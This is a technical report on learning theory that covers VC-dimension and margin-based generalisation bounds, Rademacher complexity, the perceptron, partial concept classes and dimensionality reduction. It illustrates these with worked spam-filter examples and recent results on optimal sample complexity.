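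The link between learnability and ERM also assumes that every rule labels every input. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* (Zou, 2026) studies rules that may leave some inputs unlabelled, such as a halfspace that makes no prediction near its boundary. Finite VC dimension still determines whether such a class is learnable, and Zou proves that (v + log(1/δ))/ε² examples are again enough, up to a constant. But ERM may fail, so the learner needs a different algorithm.

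### How the logarithm disappeared

For decades the upper and lower bounds differed by a logarithmic factor. In 1994 Michel Talagrand removed this factor from the general bound, showing that the error of ERM is within order √((v + log(1/δ))/n) of the error of the best rule in the class.

Removing the logarithm took longer in the case with a perfect rule, because there it comes partly from the algorithm. Ben-David and colleagues note that, for some classes, any learner that must return a rule from the class, as ERM does, cannot avoid it. Hanneke removed it by taking a majority vote among many classifiers, each trained to fit a different, overlapping part of the data. The resulting rule need not belong to the original class. Its error is of order (v + log(1/δ))/n, which matches the lower bound up to a constant.

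Later work looked for simpler methods. Kasper Green Larsen showed in 2023 that bagging, a common method that trains classifiers on random resamples of the data and lets them vote, is also optimal. In *Majority-of-Three*, Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2024) proved that the vote of just three classifiers produced by ERM has an average error of the optimal order, which a single ERM classifier cannot always reach. They conjectured that the same holds with high probability. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, proved the conjecture for classifiers trained on three separate thirds of the data. The vote is wrong only where at least two of the three classifiers are wrong, and they showed that the error regions of two independently trained classifiers overlap very little.

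Between a perfect best rule and a poor one, neither of the two rates is the right answer. Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, proved that ERM falls short of the optimum by a factor of √ln(1/L*), where L* is the true error of the best rule in the class. With L* = 1%, that is about 2.1, apart from constants. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, then constructed a learner that satisfies

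true error ≤ L* + C·(√(L*·(v + ln(1/δ))/n) + (v + ln(1/δ))/n)

with a fixed constant C, and no learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor. When L* is zero, only the fast term is left. When L* is large, the square root dominates. OpenAI's language models helped them with special cases such as rectangles, and these led them to the general argument.

The old bound is still more useful for calculation. Hanneke's proof has a constant of 1,800, so for the filter with 100 features and 100,000 emails it guarantees only an error below 1.9, compared with 0.025 from the formula with the logarithm. The new bound is smaller only when n/v exceeds roughly 2 to the power 897. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy's constant is ten million, and C is 700 million. These theorems establish how error scales with v and n, but they aren't meant for calculating specific bounds.

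An older result is more useful for judging the example. In 1994 Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth analysed an algorithm whose average error is at most v/(n + 1) when some rule in the class is perfect. For the filter with 10,000 features and 100,000 emails, that limit is 10%, so the best achievable average error on the worst distribution lies between 1.8% and 10%. Learning can therefore be possible even when the standard bound for ERM is vacuous, as it is here at 1.15. With 100 features instead of 10,000, v/(n + 1) is also about a hundred times lower, at 0.1%.

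### Structural risk minimisation

The bounds also suggest a way to choose the class. Guyon, Vapnik and colleagues describe **structural risk minimisation** as tuning a classifier's capacity to the amount of training data.

Before seeing the data, the designer fixes a sequence of classes, each contained in the next. Linear spam filters that use the 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 most common words in the language form such a sequence, because a filter on 100 words is also a filter on 1,000 words that gives the other 900 a weight of zero. Each class gets a penalty equal to the uniform bound's limit on the gap between training error and true error. The allowed failure probability δ has to cover all the classes together. The designer can give class number j the share δ/(j(j + 1)), since these shares add up to at most δ, however many classes there are. The learner then picks the rule with the lowest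 sum of training error and penalty.

The table applies the ghost-sample bound to ten million emails, with δ = 0.05 and made-up training errors.

| Words used | Training error | Penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.200 | 0.023 | 0.223 |
| 100 | 0.080 | 0.064 | 0.144 |
| 1,000 | 0.030 | 0.181 | 0.211 |
| 10,000 | 0.020 | 0.503 | 0.523 |

ERM over the largest class would choose 10,000 words, while structural risk minimisation chooses 100. With 100 million emails and the same training errors, the sum becomes 0.102 for 100 words and 0.093 for 1,000, so structural risk minimisation chooses 1,000.

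With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error of the chosen rule is at most its sum in the table, and also at most the true error of the best rule in any class of the sequence plus twice that class's penalty. The learner therefore does nearly as well as if the best class were known in advance. The method works even for the set of polynomials of all degrees, which has infinite VC dimension, because the polynomials of each degree have finite VC dimension. But the number of examples needed then depends on the degree of the polynomial that fits well, which nobody knows beforehand.

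The guarantee requires the designer to fix the sequence in advance. If the designer instead ranks words by how well they predict the training labels and keeps the top 100, the learner has in effect searched the filters on any 100 of the 10,000 words. That class is much richer than the filters on 100 words chosen in advance, so a penalty calculated from VC dimension 101 is too small.

In practice, the penalty is the weak point of structural risk minimisation. The method compares upper limits on error, and it can choose the wrong class if these are looser for some classes than for others. A penalty that is too large for every class also makes it favour classes that are too simple. With enough labelled data, comparing the four filters on a held-out test set is more accurate.

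### Capacity instead of the number of features

The ghost-sample proof doesn't use the number of features d, which enters only when someone works out the growth function or VC dimension of a particular class. Vapnik (2000), in *The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory*, makes this the main lesson of the theory. Classical statistics controls performance by reducing the dimension of the feature space. The support vector machine, Vapnik points out, instead greatly increases the dimension and relies on a large margin, the distance between the separating hyperplane and the nearest data points.

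Vapnik contrasts this with the approach that Ronald Fisher introduced in the 1920s, in which the statistician must know the form of the dependency in advance, except for the values of a finite number of parameters. The newer approach requires only some general properties of the set of functions that contains the dependency. According to Vapnik, all the elements of the support vector machine were available by the early 1970s, but it was another 25 years before researchers took capacity seriously enough to build on them.

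The sine-wave class supports one half of this view, since it has a single parameter and infinite capacity. The other half, that capacity can be low with many features, does not hold for the class of all linear classifiers on d features. The capacity of that class is d, or d + 1 with an offset, so reducing either capacity or the number of features reduces the other. Vapnik's distinction matters only if the learner has a further restriction, such as a margin, that keeps capacity low when d is large. Guyon and colleagues accordingly list the structure of the classifier, the properties of the input space and the learning algorithm as influences on capacity.

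### The worst-case objection

A bound that holds for every distribution has to allow for the worst one, and real data may be nothing like it. Suppose the emails have 10,000 features, but all emails, past and future, lie in one plane, so that the effective VC dimension is 3, as for lines. With 100,000 training emails and no training errors, the bound is then about 0.0012. For the same filter, the bound is 1.15 if it is calculated from a VC dimension of 10,001, which doesn't take into account where the data lie. The difference between the worst case and real data is even greater for neural networks, which can fit random labels and yet predict well when trained on real ones.

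Defenders of the bound can reply that, apart from constants and logarithms, the lower bounds rule out any smaller bound that holds for all distributions. Anyone who wants a better guarantee must either assume something about the distribution or measure something in the data. Hanneke lists several studies that remove the logarithm under strong restrictions on the distribution.

Random labels, which behave like biased coins, can cause the slow √(v/n) rate, but ruling them out does not always restore the fast one. Ben-David and colleagues study the case where each input has one fixed label but no rule in the class is perfect. If any two rules in the class disagree on at most K inputs, then about K^(1/3)·v^(2/3)/ε examples are enough for a fixed δ, up to logarithmic factors, whereas the general bound requires v/ε². Their algorithm combines ERM with memorising the training labels. But two linear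 classifiers on real-valued features can disagree on infinitely many inputs, and for such classes an earlier result of Ben-David and Urner shows that the number of examples must still grow as 1/ε².

The reply is correct about what a distribution-free theorem can achieve, but it does not make the bound informative about a particular data set. The bad distribution in a lower bound also changes with the sample size. Each of the 10,000 rare points in the earlier example had probability 1/n. If that distribution stays fixed while the training set grows from 100,000 to a million emails, the chance that a given rare point is absent from the training set falls from 37% to about 0.005%. A learner that remembers the labels it has seen then has an average error of at most 0.0005%, even if it gets every absent point wrong. The lower bound for a million emails is higher, at about 0.18%, because it comes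 from a different distribution with rarer points.

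## The margin as a measure of capacity that ignores dimension

Many hyperplanes may separate spam from legitimate email, and some pass much closer to the emails than others. The **margin** γ of a separating hyperplane is its distance to the nearest training point. In *Foundations of Machine Learning*, Mohri writes the distance from a point x to the hyperplane as |w·x + b|/‖w‖, where w·x is the weighted sum of the features and ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. Multiplying by the label y instead of taking the absolute value gives a signed distance, y(w·x + b)/‖w‖, which is negative for points on the wrong side. A support vector machine chooses the hyperplane with the largest margin.

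Multiplying every feature by ten also multiplies the margin γ by ten but changes no labels, so guarantees depend on the ratio of γ to the radius R of the data, not on γ alone. For hyperplanes through the origin, R is the length of the longest data vector. For hyperplanes with an offset, R can be the radius of the smallest ball that contains the data.

Some authors define the margin as a cosine instead of a distance. For hyperplanes through the origin, the cosine margin of a point is y(w·x)/(‖w‖‖x‖), which is the cosine of the angle between w and x, with its sign reversed if the label is −1. If a long email contains every word ten times as often as a short one, both have the same cosine margin, but the long email lies ten times as far from the hyperplane. No data vector is longer than R, so a separating hyperplane with distance margin γ has a cosine margin of at least γ/R. The two definitions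 agree when every email vector is scaled to unit length, which makes R = 1. From here on, γ is a distance.

### The VC dimension of large-margin hyperplanes

Vapnik's claim is that hyperplanes which separate points in a ball of radius R with margin at least γ have VC dimension at most

min(R²/γ², d) + 1,

with the fraction rounded up. *Reasoning with random sets* (2024) has 4R²/m² in place of R²/γ², which is the same thing if m is the full width of the empty strip around the hyperplane, or 2γ.

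To prove the bound for hyperplanes through the origin, suppose they can give n points x₁, …, xₙ every labelling with margin γ. Then for any labels y₁, …, yₙ there is a weight vector w of length 1 with yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ γ for every i. Summing over i gives w·(y₁x₁ + … + yₙxₙ) ≥ nγ. Since w has length 1, the signed sum in brackets has length at least nγ.

If the labels are chosen by fair coin tosses, the squared length of the signed sum has two parts. The squared lengths of the n points add up to at most nR², and the cross terms yᵢyⱼ(xᵢ·xⱼ) average to zero. Some labelling therefore has a signed sum no longer than R√n. But every signed sum has length at least nγ, so nγ ≤ R√n, which gives n ≤ R²/γ² regardless of the number of features.

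The limit is also attainable. If the n points are at right angles to each other and all have length R, the weight vector that points along their signed sum separates them with margin exactly R/√n. This needs n dimensions. Blondal, Hatami and colleagues (2026) note in *Tight list replicability bounds via a novel sphere covering theorem* that on unit vectors the VC dimension is the full d whenever γ is below 1/√d, so a margin that small does not lower capacity.

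An offset complicates the proof because it cancels from the sum only if there are as many positive labels as negative ones. Ivanov, Jung and Naszódi (2026), in *The VC dimension of partial concept classes via Radon's theorem*, put the points in pairs and toss a coin for each pair to decide which point gets +1. In this report's notation, their limit is 2R²/γ² + 2, about twice Vapnik's, but their argument also works for many other ways of measuring length.

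Vapnik's own proof assumed, without justification, that the hardest points to separate are the corners of a regular simplex, where all distances are equal. Mahoney and Narayanan (2009) report in *Learning with Spectral Kernels and Heavy-Tailed Data* that Christopher Burges pointed out the gap and Hush and Scovel later filled it. Mahoney and Narayanan's simpler proof averages over all ways to split the points into two halves. A margin of γ keeps the centres of the two halves at least 2γ apart, but their average squared distance is at most 4R²/(n − 1), which gives n ≤ R²/γ² + 1 for even n. They round R²/γ² down, which makes the bound slightly too strong for odd n. In a circle of radius 1, lines can separate the corners of an equilateral triangle in every way with margin 0.75. R²/γ² is then 1.78, so the rounded bound is 2, yet the VC dimension is 3.

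The table compares the two limits.

| Features, d | R/γ | d + 1 | R²/γ² + 1 | Limit on the VC dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 101 | 26 | 26 |
| 100 | 20 | 101 | 401 | 101 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 10,001 | 101 | 101 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 10,001 | 40,001 | 10,001 |
| Infinite | 10 | Infinite | 101 | 101 |

The last row can occur in practice. Support vector machines often use a kernel, a formula that computes inner products in a much larger feature space without constructing it. Grønlund, Kamma and Larsen note in *Near-Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Support Vector Machines* (2020) that the popular Gaussian kernel maps data into infinitely many dimensions, yet the resulting classifiers still often work well on new data.

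R²/γ² can still depend on the number of features, because R can grow with it. Suppose 10,000 features record whether each word occurs in an email, as +1 or −1. Every email then has length 100. A filter that relies on one perfectly reliable word has a margin of 1, so R²/γ² is 10,000, the same as d. A filter that gives equal weight to 400 words, of which at least 240 point to the correct label in every email, has a margin of 4, so R²/γ² is only 625. Large margins favour rules that spread their weight over many moderately informative features. Features that are pure noise raise R without raising γ.

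### A class chosen after the fact

Suppose a support vector machine separates 100,000 training emails with 10,000 features at a margin of R/10. The bound for zero training error applies only to a class fixed before anyone saw the data. The class "hyperplanes with margin R/10 on these emails" depends on the emails, so we cannot put a VC dimension of 101 into the bound to limit the true error to 2.5%. With other emails, the same machine could have returned any hyperplane, and the class of all hyperplanes has VC dimension 10,001. Structural risk minimisation does not directly help, since it also requires a sequence of classes fixed in advance.

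One might instead fix γ in advance and use what Mahoney and Narayanan call gap-tolerant classifiers. These label only the points outside a strip around the hyperplane, and any point inside the strip counts as correct. Their VC dimension is at most 101 here. But a low error for such a classifier is no help if many future emails fall inside the strip, because an actual filter must classify those too and may get them wrong.

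### Fat-shattering

The first fix was to measure the capacity of the scores w·x before taking their sign. A set of real-valued functions **γ-shatters** the points x₁, …, xₙ if there are thresholds t₁, …, tₙ such that, for every labelling, some function is above tᵢ + γ at each point labelled +1 and below tᵢ − γ at each point labelled −1. The **fat-shattering dimension** at scale γ is the size of the largest set of points that the functions γ-shatter.

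This dimension is at most R²/γ² for the scores given by weight vectors of length at most 1. The signed-sum proof still works because the thresholds contribute y₁t₁ + … + yₙtₙ to the sum, which changes sign when all the labels flip. Either a labelling or its opposite therefore has a signed sum of length at least nγ, and the two signed sums have the same length, so the bound holds for every labelling. The set of these score functions does not depend on the data, so this dimension is a legitimate measure of capacity.

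John Shawe-Taylor, Peter Bartlett, Robert Williamson and Martin Anthony used the fat-shattering dimension in 1998 to justify structural risk minimisation with a hierarchy that depends on the data. The proof again compares the training set with a ghost sample. For a fixed γ, it treats two score functions as the same if they differ by less than γ/2 on all 2n points, so a finite set of representatives can stand in for all the functions. The fat-shattering dimension limits the number of representatives needed, and the logarithm of that number is of order (R²/γ²)·ln²n. If a filter has margin γ on the training set, its representative has margin above γ/2 there. Wherever the filter errs on the ghost sample, the representative's margin is below γ/2. The coin-swapping argument then applies to the representatives. A final union bound over a sequence of values of γ extends the guarantee to whatever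 margin the learner finds.

Their general framework ranks rules by a "luckiness" function of the sample, and the margin is one such function. *A Theory of PAC Learnability of Partial Concept Classes* (Alon, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) objects that the framework's general theorems rest on "rather arcane technical conditions", and that nobody knows whether these conditions are necessary.

### Rademacher complexity

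The second repair is simpler and removes the logarithms. The **Rademacher complexity** of a set of functions on a sample x₁, …, xₙ is the average, over random signs σ₁, …, σₙ, of the largest value of

(1/n)·(σ₁f(x₁) + … + σₙf(xₙ))

that any function f in the set attains. It measures how well the set can fit pure noise. A single function has complexity 0, and a class of ±1 rules that shatters the sample has complexity 1.

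To get a margin bound, we replace the error count with a ramp loss. For a weight vector w of length 1, the ramp loss on an example is 1 if the signed distance y(w·x) is zero or less, 0 if it is at least γ, and falls linearly in between. The ramp loss is never below the error count, so its expected value is at least the true error. Its average on the training set is at most s, the share of examples with margin at most γ. We still have to bound G, the largest amount by which any weight vector's expected ramp loss exceeds its average on the training set.

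Replacing one training example changes G by at most 1/n. McDiarmid's inequality extends Hoeffding's to functions with this kind of bound, and it implies that G exceeds its expected value by more than √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) with probability at most δ.

To bound the average of G, we introduce a ghost sample and toss a coin for each pair of examples to decide whether to swap them, as in the proof of Vapnik and Chervonenkis's inequality. The training and ghost samples contribute equally, so the average of G is at most twice the Rademacher complexity of the ramp losses, averaged over samples.

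We can then exchange the ramp for the score itself. Hold all the random signs fixed except one. Averaging over that sign involves one weight vector w chosen for the plus sign and another, w′, chosen for the minus sign, and the sign contributes the difference between their ramp losses on that example. The ramp has slope at most 1/γ, so this difference is at most |w·x − w′·x|/γ. The absolute value is harmless because w and w′ can trade places without changing anything else. What is left is the expression for the scores w·x divided by γ. Doing this for each sign in turn shows that the ramp losses have at most 1/γ times the complexity of the scores. (The labels drop out, since a random sign times a label is still a random sign.)

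For the scores, the largest value of w·(σ₁x₁ + … + σₙxₙ)/n over vectors w of length 1 is the length of the signed sum divided by n. The average squared length of the signed sum is at most nR², as before, and an average length is never more than the square root of the average squared length. The complexity of the scores is therefore at most R√n/n = R/√n, and that of the ramp losses is at most R/(γ√n). Altogether, with probability at least 1 − δ, every weight vector of length 1 satisfies

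true error ≤ s + 2R/(γ√n) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

With 100,000 emails, R/γ = 10 and δ = 0.05, a filter with no training email inside the margin has a true error of at most 6.7%, whether it uses a hundred features or infinitely many. This limit assumes that γ was fixed before seeing the data. To choose γ afterwards, the learner can apply the bound at R/2, R/4, R/8 and so on, splitting δ among them as in structural risk minimisation. The learner must then treat a margin of R/10 as R/16, which raises the limit to 10.7%.

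The formula can also give a useful bound when a few points lie close to the hyperplane. If one email is R/1,000 from the hyperplane, the bound at γ = R/1,000 is vacuous. But if 99% of the emails are more than R/10 away, the bound at γ = R/10 is 7.7%, only one percentage point higher than before.

Adding a feature that always equals R turns an offset into an ordinary weight and at most quadruples R²/γ².

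R can also be misleading when a few data vectors are extremely long, as happens with word counts and other heavy-tailed data. The derivation uses only the sum of the squared lengths, so the root-mean-square length r can replace the maximum R. Mahoney and Narayanan use a different argument to reach a similar conclusion. Their bound for a hyperplane that separates the data with margin γ is of order r/(γ√n), apart from logarithms, and holds even if the data have no maximum length. However, it shrinks only as 1/√n, while separable data of bounded length allow a rate of roughly 1/n.

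### The perceptron

R²/γ² first appeared as a bound on the number of mistakes the perceptron algorithm makes. Frank Rosenblatt's 1958 algorithm starts with all weights at zero and goes through the examples one at a time. If the current weights w misclassify an example or put it exactly on the boundary, the algorithm adds yx to w. Otherwise it leaves w unchanged.

Suppose some weight vector u of length 1 separates all the examples with margin γ. Each mistake adds y(u·x) ≥ γ to u·w, so after M mistakes u·w is at least Mγ. Each mistake also adds 2y(w·x) + ‖x‖² to the squared length of w. The first term is zero or negative, since w got the example wrong, so after M mistakes ‖w‖² is at most MR². As u·w cannot exceed ‖w‖, we get Mγ ≤ R√M, and therefore

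M ≤ R²/γ².

The proof makes no assumptions about probability. The limit holds even if an adversary chooses the examples and their order, and even if the sequence is endless, as long as some hyperplane separates all the examples with margin γ.

With independent random examples, the mistake bound also limits the true error. Suppose the perceptron makes one pass through n examples and we keep its weights from a random point in the pass, start and end included. The average error of those weights equals the average number of mistakes on n + 1 examples divided by n + 1, which is at most (R²/γ²)/(n + 1). For R/γ = 10 and 100,000 emails, that is 0.1%. This bounds the average over training sets and is not a high-probability guarantee. It also requires future emails to satisfy the same margin condition.

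### How the margin bounds became tight

The bounds since 1999 differ in their logarithms and in how they treat points inside the margin. In the table, κ is R²/γ², and s is again the share of training examples with margin at most γ. Each formula bounds the true error minus s, up to a constant factor, for all weight vectors at once. The last two columns are for κ = 100 and n = 100,000, with all constants set to 1 and the δ terms omitted. These values are useful for comparing the formulas but are not guarantees.

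| Year | Limit on true error minus s | s = 0 | s = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999, only for s = 0 | (κ ln²n + ln(1/δ))/n | 0.133 | – |
| 1999, any s | √((κ ln²n + ln(1/δ))/n) | 0.364 | 0.364 |
| 2002 | √((κ + ln(1/δ))/n) | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| 2003 | κ ln n/n + √(s·κ ln n/n) + √((ln n + ln(1/δ))/n) | 0.022 | 0.056 |
| 2020 | (κ ln n + ln(1/δ))/n + √(s·(κ ln n + ln(1/δ))/n) | 0.012 | 0.045 |
| 2025 | (κ ln(en/κ) + ln(e/δ))/n + √(s·(κ ln(e/s) + ln(e/δ))/n) | 0.008 | 0.026 |

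Peter Bartlett and John Shawe-Taylor proved the two 1999 bounds using fat-shattering. In 2002 Bartlett and Shahar Mendelson used Rademacher complexity to remove the logarithm, which gives the bound derived above. But that bound shrinks only as 1/√n, even when no training point lies inside the margin. In 2003 David McAllester was the first to try to cover both cases in one formula, but the last term of his bound does not depend on s, so the bound also stays at about 1/√n when s is zero.

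Grønlund and colleagues removed the last term 17 years later and proved that the resulting bound is nearly the best possible. For some distributions, with constant probability, some weight vector has a large margin on almost all the training data but a true error about as high as the upper bound allows. A gap remained between the upper and lower bounds when s is neither very small nor a fixed fraction. At s = 10% in the table, for instance, the Rademacher bound of 2002 is smaller than the newer one. *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces* (Larsen and Schalburg, 2025) closed the gap with an upper bound that matches the lower bound up to a constant for every s. Both proofs work by randomly projecting the data to fewer dimensions.

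When s is zero, the tight bound is of order (κ/n)·ln(n/κ). Substituting R²/γ² for the VC dimension in the VC bound for zero training error gives the same order, although the substitution is invalid.

The lower bound shows that a bad large-margin classifier exists on some distributions, but a good algorithm might avoid it. Grønlund and colleagues therefore also prove that for every learning algorithm there is a distribution on which some hyperplane has margin γ on all but a share τ of the sample, yet with probability at least 1/100 the algorithm's true error exceeds τ by at least order κ/n + √(τκ/n). For separable data, a better algorithm could therefore improve the guarantee by at most a logarithmic factor.

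### Large-margin halfspaces as partial functions

Alon and colleagues stated the margin assumption without a class that depends on the data. They, and later Zou, used partial functions, which may leave some inputs unlabelled. On unit vectors, the large-margin halfspace with weight vector w gives x the sign of w·x if |w·x| ≥ γ, and no label otherwise. A class of partial functions shatters a set only if it produces every complete labelling of that set. The signed-sum proof then shows that the whole class has VC dimension at most 1/γ². The margin assumption becomes a requirement that the distribution produce only samples that some partial function in the class labels completely and correctly.

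ERM can fail on such classes even if their VC dimension is finite. In one example from Alon and colleagues, the inputs are the numbers 1 to N, and each rule answers 0 on half of them and is undefined on the rest. This class has VC dimension 0, and always answering 0 learns it perfectly. But a learner that has to return a rule from the class must work out which half is in use, which takes a number of examples proportional to N. Alon and colleagues prove that a finite VC dimension is still enough for learning by using an algorithm that uses the entire training set to label each new point.

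Alon and colleagues call a class of ordinary rules that fills in the missing labels a disambiguation, or completion. The class of all halfspaces is one completion, but its VC dimension is d. They asked whether another completion has a VC dimension that depends only on γ, and asked the same about the **Littlestone dimension**. This is the smallest number of mistakes that a learner can guarantee when an adversary presents the examples one at a time, as for the perceptron. The Littlestone dimension is never below the VC dimension. For large-margin halfspaces as partial functions, the perceptron's mistake bound implies that the Littlestone dimension is at most 1/γ².

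Blondal, Hatami and colleagues (2025) answered the Littlestone question in *Borsuk-Ulam and Replicable Learning of Large-Margin Halfspaces*, showing that for any fixed γ, every completion has a Littlestone dimension of at least order √(ln d). This bound grows extremely slowly with d, but without limit. The result leaves the VC question open, because a class can have an infinite Littlestone dimension and still have a small VC dimension, as cutoffs on a line do.

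Bourneuf, Kiladjian and Thomassé (2026) gave the same answer to the VC question in *Ramsey Obstructions to Disambiguation*, proving that, for every fixed margin, the VC dimension of every completion grows without bound as d increases, though they give no rate. OpenAI's models found the main proofs, building on the mathematicians' suggestion to use Ramsey theory, the study of patterns that must appear in any large enough structure.

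Bourneuf and colleagues treat a completion as a two-colouring of all pairs of a weight vector and a data point. The margin condition forces one colour on pairs that are very close together and the other on pairs that are nearly opposite. A recent Ramsey theorem guarantees a large, regular part of the space where the colour depends only on how far apart the two points are in each coordinate. The colour must change somewhere between close and opposite pairs. The proof uses a set of distances just before the change, where increasing the distance in any one of many coordinates switches the colour. Each of these coordinates then controls the label of a different data point, so the completion shatters all those points.

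The result shows that large margins do not help by restricting the learner to an ordinary class of small VC dimension. For any n, every completion shatters 2n points once d is large enough, so the no-free-lunch argument applies. By a theorem in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, there is then a distribution on which the largest gap between true and training error averages at least 0.25 for samples of size n.

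If a learner works for every distribution that respects the margin, the VC dimension of the rules it can return also has no limit as d grows, as Alon and colleagues had conjectured. When the distribution is uniform over finitely many points, an error smaller than the weight of a single point requires the learner to label all of them correctly, so the rules it can return form a completion. The Rademacher bound is unaffected, because it compares the true error with the share of training points inside the margin instead of with the training error.

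Even with a large margin, the number of features, d, still affects how reproducible a learner's output is. In a 2026 paper, Blondal and colleagues studied learners that, when trained on different samples from the same distribution, nearly always return one of L accurate rules. The list of rules may depend on the distribution but not on the sample. For unit vectors and margins below 1/√2, the shortest list that works at every level of accuracy has exactly d rules. The learner's output therefore becomes harder to reproduce as d grows, even though the number of examples needed for a given accuracy can stay the same.

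## The argument that projection shrinks the class, premise by premise

VC guarantees for linear classifiers get worse as the number of features grows, which suggests cutting the number of features before training. The argument for doing this has three premises:

1. Linear classifiers applied after a fixed linear map from d features to k have VC dimension k + 1 instead of d + 1.
2. A smaller VC dimension gives a smaller limit on the gap between training error and true error.
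3. The map raises the training error by less than it lowers this limit.

If all three premises hold, the guarantee on true error improves. Blum (2006), in *Random Projection, Margins, Kernels, and Feature-Selection*, uses this reasoning to explain why a large margin makes learning easy. Blum calls the task "'really' a low-dimensional problem after all" because data with a large margin stay separable after a random projection to few dimensions.

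How much the training error rises depends on the data and the map. The other two premises are theorems only when the map does not depend on the training data, and in practice people often fit the map to that data.

### Linear classifiers after a fixed map

Let A be a matrix with k rows that turns an email x into the k numbers Ax. A classifier on these numbers predicts the sign of w·Ax + b. Suppose such classifiers shatter m emails. Two emails that A maps to the same point always get the same label, so A must map the m emails to m different points. Linear classifiers on k features shatter these points, so m is at most k + 1 by Radon's theorem.

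For the lower bound, assume that no row of A is a combination of the others. Every list of k numbers is then the image of some input, so we can pick inputs whose images are the origin and the k unit vectors. Linear classifiers shatter those k + 1 images and therefore the inputs too. The VC dimension is exactly k + 1, whether d is ten thousand or a million. (If only r of the rows are independent, it is r + 1.)

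The same rule can be written using the original features, because w·Ax equals (Aᵀw)·x, where Aᵀ is A with rows and columns exchanged. The weight vector Aᵀw is a combination of the rows of A, so projecting the data restricts the weight vector to a k-dimensional subspace. Every projected classifier is therefore also a linear classifier on all d features, so projection can never lower the approximation error or the lowest achievable training error. Any benefit for ERM has to come from a smaller estimation error.

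The proof also requires the classifier to be linear after the map, because fewer inputs mean less capacity only if the kind of rule stays the same. If a designer reduces 1,000 features to 100 and then, because training now takes less compute, switches from a linear classifier to thresholded polynomials of degree 2, the VC dimension rises from 1,001 to 5,151. The sine-wave rule is the extreme case, with one input and infinite VC dimension.

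### A lower limit is not a lower error

With ten million emails and δ = 0.05, the ghost-sample bound limits the gap between training and true error to 0.503 for a linear filter on 10,000 features and to 0.064 for one on 100. Suppose a projection from 10,000 features to 100 raises the training error from 2% to 30%. The guaranteed maximum true error still falls from 52.3% to 36.4%. But the bound applies in both directions, so the projected filter's true error is at least 23.6%, while the original's may be close to 2%. The projection may therefore have made the filter far worse, even though all three premises hold. The looser the original bound, the more damage a projection can do while still improving the guarantee.

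Showing that projection lowers the error itself requires assumptions about the data and the learner. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, assume two classes that form round Gaussian clouds of equal width. Their learner averages the training points of each class and assigns a new point to the class with the nearer average. Processing the data adds no information, so it cannot improve on the optimal classifier for the true distribution. With finitely many examples, though, the two averages are noisy, and every extra feature adds noise. Turgeman and Tirer consider maps to k orthogonal directions that keep the full distance between the class means. When both classes have equally many training examples, such a map lowers their approximation to the error at every finite sample size.

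For example, with 10,000 features, 100 training examples per class, and class means four standard deviations apart, their formula gives an error of about 29% on the original data and 3.0% after reduction to 100 dimensions. The best possible classifier has an error of 2.3%. A random projection to 100 dimensions would keep only about 1% of the squared distance between the means, and the same formula gives an error of 48%, barely better than guessing. Both maps lead to a VC dimension of 101, so the gain comes from which directions the map keeps. Turgeman and Tirer show that a learner can find suitable directions from enough unlabelled data.

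### A map that ignores the data

The VC bound applies to any map A chosen independently of the training set, even a bad one. If someone draws A at random without looking at the training set, the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ for each possible matrix, and therefore for the one drawn. The same guarantee applies to a map fitted to another company's emails, provided those emails are independent of the training set.

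Kabán and Durrant (2017), in *Structure-aware error bounds for linear classification with the zero-one loss*, state the full trade-off for random matrices. Their bound starts from the training error of any fixed classifier on the original features and has k + 1 where the usual bound has d. It then adds terms for the probability that the random map moves correctly classified emails to the wrong side of the hyperplane. They point out that the total can be smaller than the original bound if the added terms are negligible for some k below d.

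Keeping the best of several random maps uses the data, but it weakens the guarantee only slightly. With 1,000 candidate maps fixed in advance, the union bound gives each a failure probability of δ/1,000. For 100 dimensions, 100,000 emails and no training errors, this raises the limit on true error from 2.51% to 2.53%.

### PCA fitted to the training inputs

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the k orthogonal directions in which the data vary most and describes each email by its coordinates along them. Unlike a random map, PCA depends on the training inputs, so the ghost-sample proof fails for it even though it doesn't use the labels.

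Swapping training and ghost examples changes no probabilities as long as the functions stay the same. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) also uses this step for Rademacher complexity. The functions don't stay the same if they include a PCA map fitted to the training examples, because a swap then changes the map.

Such a map can affect the two halves very differently. Suppose there are 100 training emails and 10,000 features of independent noise with equal variance. Using PCA without centring to reduce the data to 100 dimensions keeps the full length of every training email, because 100 emails span at most 100 dimensions. But it keeps only about 1% of the squared length of a new email.

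The bound can fail completely with a more flexible label-free map. Suppose the map's single output is 1 for every email in the training set and 0 for any other, all emails are spam, and no two are alike. The rule "spam if the output is 1" then has a training error of 0 and a true error of 1, although linear classifiers on one feature have VC dimension 2. PCA cannot memorise its inputs like this, but a valid guarantee has to use some property of PCA that prevents it, and the VC dimension k + 1 is not such a property.

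One remedy is to fit PCA to separate unlabelled emails, which are usually cheap. The map is then independent of the labelled sample, and the VC dimension of k + 1 is legitimate again. Blum describes an even simpler use of unlabelled data. Pick some unlabelled emails as reference points and describe each email by its similarity to each of them, as measured by a kernel. If the data have cosine margin γ in the kernel's feature space, then

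(8/ε)·(1/γ² + ln(1/δ))

reference points are enough for some linear classifier on the new features to have an error of at most ε, with probability 1 − δ. For γ = 0.1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is about 82,400 features, so this is a reduction only if the kernel's feature space is larger still. Blum gets down to order (1/γ²)·ln(1/(εδ)) with a more elaborate mapping.

Without unlabelled emails, the learner can split the training set and fit the map on one part. This works well if the map is fitted once, but procedures that keep returning to the data need much more of it. *Sparse Principal Component Analysis with Energy Profile Dependent Sample Complexity* (2025) studies a method that reselects its features over k rounds, and notes that using fresh data for every round would multiply the required sample size by k.

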